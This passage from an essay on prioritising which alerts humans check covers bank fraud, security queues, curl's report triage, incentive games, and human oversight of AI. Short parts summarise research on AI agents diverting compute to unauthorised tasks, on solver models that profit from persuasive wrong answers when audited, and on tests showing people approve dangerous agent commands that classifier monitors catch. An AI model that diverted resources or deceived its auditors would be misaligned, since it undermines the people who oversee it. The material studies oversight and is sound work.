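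Suppose the bank's system raises 200 alerts a day and each takes 10 minutes to check. Checking them all would take about 33 hours, but two analysts have only 16 hours between them, enough for 96 checks. The bank pays their wages however many alerts they check, so c now covers only extra costs, such as a fee of 3 for looking up a payment in an outside database.

Without a check, the bank expects to lose the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F. The best measure for ranking alerts is therefore the loss that a check avoids per minute:

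(the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F, minus c) / minutes per check

The table applies this to 200 alerts with roughly the same mix of scores as the bank's 5,850.

| Score | Alerts a day | Best response without a check | Saved per check | Saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 70 | Ignore | 69 | 6.9 |
| 50% | 20 | Accept | 47 | 4.7 |
| 2% | 96 | Ignore | 15 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 14 | Accept | 2 | 0.2 |

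Each of these checks saves money, so with enough staff the bank should make all 200. If it can make only 96, it should check the 70 alerts scored 8%, the 20 scored 50% and six of those scored 2%. It should ignore the other 90 alerts scored 2% and block the 14 payments scored 95% without a check.

One more minute of an analyst's time would go towards checking another 2% alert and save 1.5. Economists call this saving the shadow price of a minute. A 10-minute check therefore costs a fee of 3 plus 15 for the time, or 18 in total. At that cost, the ordinary checking range runs from 2% to 82%, so analysts don't check the 95% alerts. If only the fee counted, the range would extend to 97% and include them.

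The price of checking time depends on how many analysts are at work. If one of the two is off sick, the other's 48 checks should all go to 8% alerts, the price rises to 6.9 a minute, and the bank should block payments scored 50% without a check. A third analyst would save 720 a day and cost 480 at 60 an hour, so the bank should hire one.

The length of each check matters as much as the score. If analysts could check a 2% alert in two minutes, doing so would save 7.5 a minute, more than anything in the table. Checking a 50% alert for 40 minutes would save less than 1.2 a minute, and the bank should block that payment instead.

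Analysts can start before they have seen the whole day's alerts. The bank can use previous days to estimate the price of an analyst's minute, then have analysts check a new alert only if doing so saves more than that per minute. The ranking assumes that a few hours' wait does no harm. If a thief is still spending, the bank also needs to count the expected loss from the wait.

### What happens to the alerts nobody checks

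If the analysts check alerts in order of arrival, they reach 48% of each group and spend more than half of their time on the two groups where a check saves the least. How much this costs the bank depends on what it does with the unchecked alerts.

| Which alerts the analysts check | Daily cost if each unchecked alert gets its best response | Daily cost if the bank ignores every unchecked alert |
|---|---|---|
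| Most saved per minute first | 1,980 | 13,880 |
| Highest score first | 2,590 | 2,590 |
| First come, first served | 4,360 | 14,710 |

First come, first served costs more than twice as much as the best ranking, even when the bank treats the unchecked alerts sensibly. The danger is much bigger in the many queues where an unopened alert expires, which amounts to ignoring it (right-hand column). Ignoring a payment scored 95% has an expected cost of 855, compared with 5 for blocking it.

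If unchecked alerts expire, a check is the only way to stop a fraud, and it saves pM − c, so analysts should start with the highest scores. The bank has to decide what happens to unchecked alerts before it can choose the right order for the queue.

### Checking a few low-ranked alerts at random

The ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. If thieves change their methods, 5% of the payments given a 2% probability of fraud may be fraudulent, and a bank that never checks those payments may not notice for a long time.

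In the example, six checks a day already go to the 2% group, so choosing those six at random costs nothing. If that group's true share were 5%, a minute of checking would be worth 4.2 instead of 1.5, and a third analyst would save about 2,000 a day. The bank also needs to check a sample of the payments it would otherwise block unchecked. Each of those checks saves 2 but takes the place of a check worth 15, so doing one a day costs the bank 13 a day.

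The choice has to be random. If analysts pick the low-ranked alerts that look most suspicious to them, they will find more fraud than the group really contains. (Planting test cases in the queue answers a different question, which is whether analysts check properly.)

Small samples take time to show whether the score is right. In 20 working days the analysts would check 120 of these payments. They would expect to find two or three frauds if the score is right, or six if the true share is 5%. Even with a correct score, they would find five or more in about one month in ten.

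### Using an AI to make the sample go further

An AI can read many more payments than the analysts can, but it makes mistakes. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* presents SCALE, a procedure for deciding when the AI's reading is enough and when a human check is needed. SCALE tests which of two values, such as 2% or 5%, is the true share in a whole group.

The user first collects a pool of items whose size is fixed in advance. As AI and human readings of these items come in, SCALE updates the ratio of how probable the results so far would be under each of the two shares. If a person finds a fraud, the ratio shifts by a factor of 2.5 in favour of the 5% share, because frauds would be 2.5 times as common under that share. If the person finds a genuine payment, the ratio shifts back by about 3%. SCALE stops when the ratio favours either share strongly enough.

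The AI's readings move the ratio less. Suppose the AI flags 90% of frauds and 10% of genuine payments. It would flag 11.6% of the group if the true share were 2% and 14% if it were 5%, so one flag moves the ratio by a factor of only about 1.2. The flag is more useful for choosing what a person should check. By the paper's measure, a human check on a flagged payment adds, on average, more than 40 times as much evidence as one on an unflagged payment. SCALE sends people the items where their answers would add the most evidence, and changes its mix of AI and human readings as the ratio begins to favour one answer.

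The user sets a limit on the probability of each wrong conclusion. For limits of 5%, SCALE stops when the ratio is somewhat above 20 to 1. If the pool runs out first, it switches to a conventional test that it selected before seeing any data and that uses only human or only AI readings. This keeps both error rates within their limits at any sample size. As the limits approach zero, SCALE's cost approaches the lowest that any valid method could achieve.

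The paper simulated SCALE with different prices for a human check. SCALE cost up to 36% less than human-only or AI-only testing, whichever was cheaper, and up to 39% less under stricter error limits. The saving was small when human checks were very cheap or very expensive, because either the human or the AI was then clearly the better choice.

SCALE assumes that people are always right, that items are independent, and that the AI's error rates are known. The bank can avoid the last assumption by having both the AI and people read a pilot sample, but it has to pay for this. A hundred similar payments from one gang would not be independent. Because the verdict concerns the whole group, the bank could learn from it that its 2% score is wrong, but not which payments to block.

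### Charging the alarm for attention

An alert system can also weigh whether a message is worth an interruption. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes such a system for email. The system estimates how fast a message loses value and how long the user would take to look at it unprompted, then multiplies the two to get the benefit of an alert. It interrupts only if this benefit exceeds the expected cost of the interruption, which it infers from clues such as the user's calendar, typing and the sound of conversation in the room.

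At the bank, a payment with a p of 0.154 and possible further harm of 30 a minute loses about 4.6 a minute on average. If an analyst would open the queue in 10 minutes anyway, waiting loses about 46 on average, so interrupting the analyst now is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Horvitz and colleagues also allow the system to group several messages into one alert, so the user is interrupted once instead of many times.

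A simpler method is to limit alarms with an attention budget. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, used one in a competition for AI agents that ran a simulated power grid. Each alarm to the human operator used one unit. The budget refilled at 1.5 units a day and held at most three, so an agent could raise at most three alarms in quick succession. An alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout, and it scored highest at 35 minutes. An agent that let the grid fail without a valid alarm lost 200 points.

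The budget discourages agents from raising alarms all the time, but it is a crude limit because an alarm uses one unit whether the operator is idle or handling an emergency. Once the budget is full, an agent can't save any more attention for later, so it has little reason to hold back a doubtful alarm.

### Security operations centres

Security analysts face the same problem with much lower probabilities. At the large site where only about 0.01% of daily alerts belonged to a true attack, analysts picking alerts at random would need to check 10,000 on average to find one that did. At 15 minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of one person's work.

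Even so, each of those checks might be worth the wages spent on it. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. If every missed attack led to a breach of that size, ignoring one alert would cost $488 on average, far more than 15 minutes' wages. Using $4.88 million for M is probably much too high, since many attacks fail or trigger other alerts. But the example shows why a manager can't decide what to check by asking whether each check is worth its wages.

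According to the survey, overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts, skim the queue by severity and rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Sorting by severity uses only M and ignores how likely the alert is to be true and how long the check takes, so a severe alert that is very unlikely to be true can displace several that analysts could resolve in minutes. The survey recommends testing a ranking system on the number of alerts that analysts can handle in a day, which would be 96 at the bank, and comparing it with a ranking by severity alone.

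The share of alerts that nobody ever investigates is poorly documented. Ndichu and colleagues cite industry reports for alert volumes and backlogs, and only a small part of the research they review comes from working centres. Vendors' surveys mostly record opinions. In a survey by the company Filigran, described by Maundrill (2026) in *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams*, 26% of 168 security leaders named false positives and low-priority alerts as their biggest waste of time, but this figure doesn't show how many alerts they leave unopened.

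A high share of unchecked alerts isn't necessarily a failure. The invented bank leaves 52% of its alerts unchecked, but it has decided what to do with each of them. The survey measures the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, which would be zero for the bank.

### Software flaws found by AI

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but people still do much of the checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 new entries in the public catalogue of software flaws by early November, or about 300 a day. Only 442 of these came from Anthropic.

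In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports what it finds to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. By May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was reporting that progress was limited by verification, disclosure and patching rather than by the search for flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard gave these figures for open-source software on 2 November.

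| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a lower count from VulnCheck's analysis, which found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 reported but not yet fixed. The counts differ because, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Depending on the count, maintainers have fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them. These shares should rise,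 since many reports are recent. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the subject.

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they had reviewed only 17% of the total. Anthropic says it gives priority to critical and serious flaws, so the reviewed group may not be typical. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen candidates from the remainder would give a much better estimate of the remainder's confirmation rate. The 94.2% also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

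Waiting can also waste the work of finding and checking a flaw. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

More checking may not help if maintainers have no time to write patches, because confirming another flaw changes nothing. In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. A spare hour on such a project is better spent writing a patch than checking another alert.

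Anthropic has since offered maintainers more reports, faster, through its *OSS Scanner*, which sends reports that no person has reviewed to projects that sign up. Anthropic intends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers know their own code and may check a report more quickly than an outside firm, but the checking now takes up their time.

### How the curl project changed its rules

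Daniel Stenberg's project curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, shows how much time such reports can take. Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that curl was receiving three or four security reports a week. Assessing one took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members. By late October 2026, about ten were arriving each day, according to the newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026). Ten reports a day would take the team 30 hours even if each took only three.

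Poireault reports that curl received 45 reports from Anthropic, of which Stenberg had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. The predictive value was therefore between 18% and 44%, far below 94.2%. This estimate comes from one project and a small number of reports, but it is the one that matters to curl's maintainers when they decide how to use their time.

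The AI's own severity ratings may not help much in ranking alerts. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, and keeps only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes the change as a way to survive an "avalanche" of reports. The team could quickly place over 90% of past submissions below high severity, so a short first check separates the reports that need secrecy from the rest. The project labels each public report as awaiting assessment, harmless or a confirmed flaw, and invites anyone to comment (Stenberg, *Scrutinize our assessments*, 2026).

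This lets more people check without enlarging the team, but it also lets attackers see minor flaws before a patch exists. In terms of the ranking, curl accepts a somewhat larger loss on flaws with a small M so that its security team has more time for flaws with a large M.

The project has also tried to make each submission quicker to check. curl's disclosure policy asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated text. curl also now limits each contributor to two open proposed code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI, which is close to an attention budget.

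## Allowing for people whose interests differ from the organisation's

When someone sends curl an AI-generated report, the security team, not the sender, has to spend hours assessing it. The checking range doesn't account for such differences, because it is calculated as if one decision-maker did all the work and bore all the losses. At the bank, the analyst who decides whether to check an alert also does the checking, but the bank bears most of the loss from a mistake.

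### When skipping suits the checker

Let b be the share of M and F that the analyst bears, perhaps through a smaller bonus or a reprimand. If the analyst also bears all of c, a check suits the analyst only when

c/(bM) < p < 1 − c/(bF)

With c at 9 and b at one-fifth, this range is 0.05 to 0.55, while the bank wants checks from 0.01 to 0.91. The analyst behaves like someone who bears every loss in full but pays 45 for a check. If a check costs the analyst more than 18, no alert is worth checking for the analyst, although the bank would gain from some checks as long as they cost less than 90.

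The bank and the analyst disagree about the 2,800 payments with a score of 2%. Checking them all costs 25,200. Ignoring them lets through 56 frauds, which cost 50,400, so the checks would save 25,200 overall. But the analyst would feel the full cost of checking and only 10,080 of the fraud losses, and is therefore 15,120 better off skipping the checks.

The analyst may also be held more responsible for one kind of mistake than the other. An analyst who is blamed for missed fraud but not for blocked customers can block every flagged payment without personal consequences, so a heavier penalty for misses won't make that analyst check any alerts.

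### Paying for checks, sharing losses and penalising skips

The bank can make the two ranges match by changing the analyst's share of the checking cost. Suppose it covers four-fifths of c, for example by counting most of the checking time towards the analyst's daily target. The analyst then bears 1.80 per check and a fifth of the losses, so the range is again 0.01 to 0.91. The analyst's shares of cost and loss have to be equal. If the bank covers all of c, the analyst has no reason to skip a check even when p is 0.001.

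Raising b also works in theory, but few employees could bear 900 for a missed fraud, and those who could would want higher pay for the risk.

A penalty for skipping checks works only if someone finds out that a check was skipped. Ignoring a payment scored 2% costs the analyst 3.60 on average and checking it costs 9, so the expected penalty has to exceed 5.40. If a supervisor re-examines one alert in twenty, the penalty itself has to exceed 108. Re-examining an alert is also a check, and the supervisor may have reasons to skip it too.

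The bank can easily count the frauds an analyst finds, but the count can be a misleading basis for pay because checking also deters fraud. An analyst who checks 10% of payments when 500 are fraudulent finds 50 frauds. One who checks half of all payments finds the same number if the stricter checking has cut fraud to 100. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only how many offenders its agent detects. It shows that when several levels of monitoring give the same count, the authority can get its agent to adopt only the lowest. The result reverses if the agent strongly wants to reduce crime for its own sake.

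An organisation can also bear too little of the harm it does to others. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, which raises the risk of a loss to everyone. Each investor in AI capacity takes that risk as given. In this model, more spending on verification doesn't necessarily help. When all firms verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert capacity.

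### Compulsory checks that become a formality

If the bank makes checks compulsory, it can often enforce only that they are recorded. Suppose ticking a box costs the analyst 1 and a real check costs 9. For a payment scored 2%, ticking the box and letting the payment through costs the analyst 4.60 on average, so the analyst does that instead of checking. The records then show 2,800 completed checks, and all 56 frauds get through. This is worse than openly skipping the checks, because nobody has a reason to look at those payments again.

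Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain high-risk drugs. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review from 2026, warns that a documented double-check may not have been independent or attentive. It lists heavy workloads and a low perceived need among the barriers to double-checking. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check, though the result doesn't show why they left out the others. Staff who doubt the value of double-checking may be right. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a review that found too little evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, but most of the studies in that review hadn't established whether nurses checked independently.

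### When the person being watched responds

The calculations so far assume the bank can't influence p. That is reasonable for a milk sensor, which fails just as often whether or not the operator climbs the ladder, but a fraudster may give up if checks are common.

Suppose one group of payments comes from merchants who can each choose whether to submit a fraudulent charge. A merchant who does so gains g if the bank doesn't check the payment and loses k if it does. If the bank checks a share y of payments, the merchant's expected gain from fraud is

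(1 − y)g − yk

This is zero when y = g/(g + k). If a share x of payments are fraudulent, the bank loses xM on average per unchecked payment. A check costs c, which equals that loss when x = c/M.

Neither side can settle at any other rate. If the bank checked more often, fraud would become unprofitable, and the bank would find none and cut back its checks. If it checked less often, fraud would spread until checks were worth making again. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out this standard result, in which each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's pay-offs. The offence rate c/M is also the lower limit of the checking range, so offenders bring p to the point where the bank is indifferent between checking and ignoring.

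When g is 100 and k is 400, the bank checks 20% of payments whatever a check costs. The last column of the table shows what the bank would pay if it could commit to a fixed checking rate.

| Cost of a check | Offence rate | Checking rate | Bank's cost per payment | Cost per payment if the bank commits to checking 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1% | 20% | 9 | 1.89 |
| 45 | 5% | 20% | 45 | 9.45 |
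| 90 | 10% | 20% | 90 | 18.90 |

**More expensive checks therefore lead to more offences, while the checking rate stays the same.** A manager who tracked only the number of checks would see no change as fraud rose from 1% to 5%. Most of the benefit of cheaper checks comes from deterrence. When c falls from 45 to 9, the bank saves 36 per payment: 7.20 in spending on checks and 28.80 in fraud losses. A harsher penalty doesn't reduce offences. If k rises from 400 to 900, the bank checks 10% of payments instead of 20%, and the offence rate stays at c/M.

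The analyst's private interests make this worse. An analyst who bears all of the checking cost c but only a fifth of the loss M is indifferent about checking when a check costs 9 and 5% of payments are fraudulent. Merchants who learn this will commit five times as much fraud as they would if the analyst bore the full loss.

The pattern ends at c = 90, where the offence rate is 10%, the bank's break-even probability. At that point, blocking a payment without checking it costs the bank no more than checking it. If checks become more expensive than this, the bank should block some payments without a check. The offence rate then stops rising, as long as offenders lose something when an attempt is blocked.

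The equilibrium also assumes that the bank decides about each payment as it comes. If the bank instead publicly commits to checking 21% of payments and keeps its word, a merchant who commits fraud will lose 5 on average. Merchants who know the figures and want to make money will then stop, and the bank will pay only for the checks. But once fraud stops, p is zero, so a bank that follows the rule for single alerts will ignore every payment, and fraud will return.

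### How far people behave like this

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the theory on 196 people in Leipzig. Some could steal from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the fine was 6 points in half of the experiment and 25 in the other half. In theory, people should have stolen half of the time under either fine, and inspections should have fallen from 83% to 20% under the higher one. Instead, the higher fine reduced both theft and inspections, with a stronger effect on theft.

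Rauhut (2015) changed inspectors' incentives in an experiment with 200 people, reported in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* Stronger incentives reduced crime, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspections, which the theory doesn't predict. People apparently respond to their own pay-offs more than the theory assumes. If so, more expensive checks would probably reduce checking as well as increase offences, and harsher penalties would deter more than they do in the theory's equilibrium.

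Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations replace calculating players with people who copy more successful peers. In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour or the other, and high penalties make crime more likely to be the one that disappears. When inspectors are very scarce, penalties have no effect, and a population that starts with little crime ends with nothing but crime. A likely reason is that inspecting is at first less rewarding than not inspecting, so it dies out and leaves no inspectors to copy. A real bank, unlike the simulated population, could order its staff to start checking again.

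*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same game to a pair of AI models. A "solver" can gain from a persuasive wrong answer, and an "auditor" uses resources to inspect it. As at the bank, a harsher penalty only reduces auditing in equilibrium. The researchers therefore adjusted the rewards during training instead of fixing them in advance. In programming tasks with a small language model, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baselines.

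Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that firms usually incur lower costs if they allow for attackers' responses when setting an alarm threshold. But when allowing for those responses barely changes the threshold, ignoring them costs the same or less. Ignoring them also requires only an estimate of how likely an attack is, whereas allowing for them requires the attacker's gains and losses, which are harder to estimate. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* replies that ordinary decision analysis can handle many such situations just as well.

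### Warning people before an audit

A bank or hospital with too few auditors to deter everyone can stop more offences by issuing warnings. Suppose auditors can check only 10% of suspicious requests, and g and k are still 100 and 400. An offender then expects to gain 50, so the offence goes ahead and succeeds 90% of the time. Now suppose the system warns half of the requesters that they may be audited, and the auditors check 20% of the requests that go ahead after a warning and no others. An offender who sees a warning expects to gain nothing by continuing and can be expected to quit. Offences now succeed only 50% of the time, with no extra audit capacity.

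Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, analyse this kind of audit game for hospital staff who might look up patients' records without a good reason. They prove that the best warning scheme leaves the probability of an audit unchanged and never makes the auditor worse off. But warnings also deter honest staff, and if this does too much harm, the best scheme sends none. An offender could also quit after each warning and retry until none appears. To prevent this, the researchers reserve part of the audit budget for repeated requests.

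They tested the scheme on records of more than 10 million accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which produced about 460 alerts a day. When each honest user put off counted as a small loss, warnings improved the auditor's expected result by 16% with a budget of 30 audits a day and by 77% with a budget of 70. With a larger loss per user and a larger reserve, the gains were 3% and 62%. The test used real access records and a real finding that 18.6% of users quit when warned, but it doesn't show that warnings deter real snoopers, because the attacker was imaginary and perfectly rational and the pay-offs drew on one expert's judgement.

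### Checkers who rely on each other

Adding a second checker can reduce the amount of checking. For an analyst who bears all of c and a fifth of M, letting through one of the bank's alerts with a p of 0.154 costs about 28 on average and checking it costs 9, so an analyst working alone checks every such alert. If two such analysts share the queue and either can do the check, each prefers to skip it when the other is more than about 68% likely to do it. If both check at that rate, about 11% of these alerts go unchecked. The bank can avoid this by making one person responsible for each alert.

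Checkers can also mislead those who come after them. Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025), in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, model a line of firms that own machines of the same design and decide in turn whether to replace them. Each firm has a private clue that is right three times in four, and sees what earlier firms did. It can pay for a test that detects a real fault half the time and never gives a false alarm. A firm that proves a fault earns a bounty. In an information cascade, the earlier choices outweigh any one firm's clue, and every later firm copies them.

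If the design is sound, firms settle on replacing their machines 31% of the time without tests and never with them. If it is faulty, they settle on keeping their machines 7.7% of the time without tests and about 14% with them. Without tests, a first firm whose clue points to a fault replaces its machine, and the others follow. With tests, that firm tests first and often finds nothing. Later firms then put the chance of a fault at 60% instead of 75%, and two reassuring clues in a row are enough to make everyone keep a faulty machine. If sound and faulty designs are equally common, tests still reduce the average error from 19% to 7%.

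A larger bounty doesn't always reduce mistakes either. In a version with cheaper tests and weaker clues, the chance of wrongly keeping faulty machines is 1 in 9 with a bounty of 0.25, 1 in 8 with a bounty of 0.5, and 1 in 16 once the bounty exceeds 1 (a correct decision is worth 1).

These results are proofs about ideal reasoners who see every failed test and know how reliable it was. Staff who see only "checked, nothing found" could be misled more easily, so the bank should record what each check involved.

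### Unchecked reliance that spreads

People may also stop checking because their colleagues have stopped. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. When they learn only from each other's results, their trust in the AI converges but the average level of overreliance stays the same. But when seeing others accept answers unchecked makes that choice more attractive, the share of answers that people verify falls, from 29% with no such social pressure to 0.2% at its highest setting.

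Biswas then tries three remedies in a population that verifies only 4% of answers. Cutting the cost of verification by three-quarters raises this to 12%, weakening the social pressure raises it to 17%, and making verification visible to others raises it to 100%. The comparison favours visibility because Biswas made its effect on people more than three times as strong as the pressure it had to overcome. With a weaker effect, verification recovers only partly. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, the cost of verification has the strongest influence on overreliance in such populations. Biswas presents the results as hypotheses and hasn't fitted the model to data from real workplaces.

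### Skill that fades without use

Analysts who rarely check alerts may get worse at it. If the sensitivity of the bank's imperfect check fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the maximum value of a check would drop from 76.5 to 40.5. Fewer alerts would then be worth checking, and analysts would get even less practice.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff work with an automated checker that sometimes fails. Staff lose skill unless the organisation pays for practice or training. A better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working, so the organisation maintains less of it. In their simulation, staff with the weakest checker detect 86.8% of errors while it works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. Retraining starts at once, and after ten periods the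 gap between the two groups during a failure narrows to about 6 percentage points.

The simulated organisation counts all the harm from missed errors, so it isn't being careless. Over a long period, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With a mid-quality checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

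Real evidence of fading skill comes from other kinds of work. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but changes in their effort or in their patients could also explain the fall. Among 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted how well they flew manually better than total experience did. No study that Gan and Gan cite shows that less practice at checking makes people miss more errors later, or shows how long they need to recover.

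Some regulators require practice anyway. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. For people who check automated work, Gan and Gan propose setting the minimum amount of practice by testing how many planted errors these people can find without the automated checker.

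## Finding out whether checks are being skipped in a working system

An organisation that has decided which alerts are worth checking still needs to know whether its staff check them. It usually knows how often they let a flagged item through. Most flagged payments at a bank are genuine, so an analyst who examines every one will still release nearly all of them. A high release rate therefore doesn't by itself show that staff are careless.

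Suppose two analysts each handle 1,000 payments with a 2% probability of fraud, so each receives 20 fraudulent payments. Both release 97% of the payments. The first analyst checks every payment, while the second checks none and blocks 30 at random.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Payments released | 970 | 970 |
| Frauds blocked, out of 20 | 18 | 0.6 on average |
| Genuine payments blocked | 12 | 29.4 on average |
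| Cost of the mistakes | 3,000 | 20,400 |

The second analyst costs the bank more than the 18,000 it would lose by releasing all 1,000 payments unchecked. The first analyst's work is worth paying for at 9 per check, when the checks and mistakes cost 12,000 in total. At 18 per check they cost 21,000, and the bank would do better to release everything. The bank can't tell from the release rate whether anyone skipped the checks, or whether skipping them was a mistake.

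The number of payments an analyst blocks is the most frauds they can have caught. If 50 of 1,000 payments were fraudulent and the analyst blocked 30, at least 20 frauds got through.

### Tests that can reveal a skipped check

The most direct test is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. With five planted frauds, the first analyst would almost certainly catch at least three, and the second would almost certainly catch fewer. Estimating a detection rate takes more cases. Even if an analyst catches 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

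Planted cases have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, and a missed one must do no harm. They should also be rare, because people may look harder when problems turn up more often. Twenty planted frauds among the second analyst's 1,000 payments would double the share of fraud. A bank can avoid this problem by re-examining a random sample of released payments instead, but that takes much more work. A sample of 100 payments released by the second analyst would contain about two frauds, with a 13% chance of containing none.

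Time per decision is easier to collect. If it takes 30 seconds to read a customer's payment history, an analyst who decides in three seconds hasn't read it. A long decision time is much weaker evidence that the analyst did read it, since it may include time spent waiting. Logs can also record whether the analyst opened the evidence that could have changed the decision, although an analyst can open a page without understanding it.

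Comparing decisions made early and late in a shift also helps. If reviewers catch a smaller share of planted cases later in the shift, that suggests fatigue or growing habit. A rise in the release rate is weaker evidence, because the later payments might just have been safer.

### People who check and still miss the problem

A study of people working with an AI coding agent shows that checking activity can be a poor guide to how well people detect defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed the supplied tests in another two. In the remaining two, its code passed the tests but contained a defect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

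Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The table shows the main route to a fix, and participants fixed two more defects in other ways.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
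| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

A manager who counted checks would find that 92% of these tasks had one. In one task, the agent's code for a running bill ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not.

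Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They still did some extra checking on about 92% of silent-defect tasks, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were apparently choosing better checks, although practice may also have helped.

Participants spent longer on tasks where they dealt with the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it overstates how much longer the successful checks took. Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so measuring diligence by keystrokes could easily rank them lowest.

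Asking people how confident they were was nearly useless, because they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked better, as long as the researchers compared answers from the same person. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they caught.

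In the study, the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so a test with only one or two planted cases may mostly measure how hard those cases are.

### Permission requests in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Each request works as an alert that an action may need attention, so a user who approves it without reading it is in effect ignoring the alert.

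Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic reads the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The comparison with plans gives this reading some support, but people can also reject a harmless plan because they want a different design.

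Anthropic also ran a planted-case test, which is much better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers reportedly caught it 143 times, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, an AI model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. These included 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier allowed.

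Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users reject 3% of all requests, so if the testers' overall rejection rate was similar, they were hardly telling dangerous commands from routine ones late in a session.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to support making the classifier the default. The design also leaves several things open:

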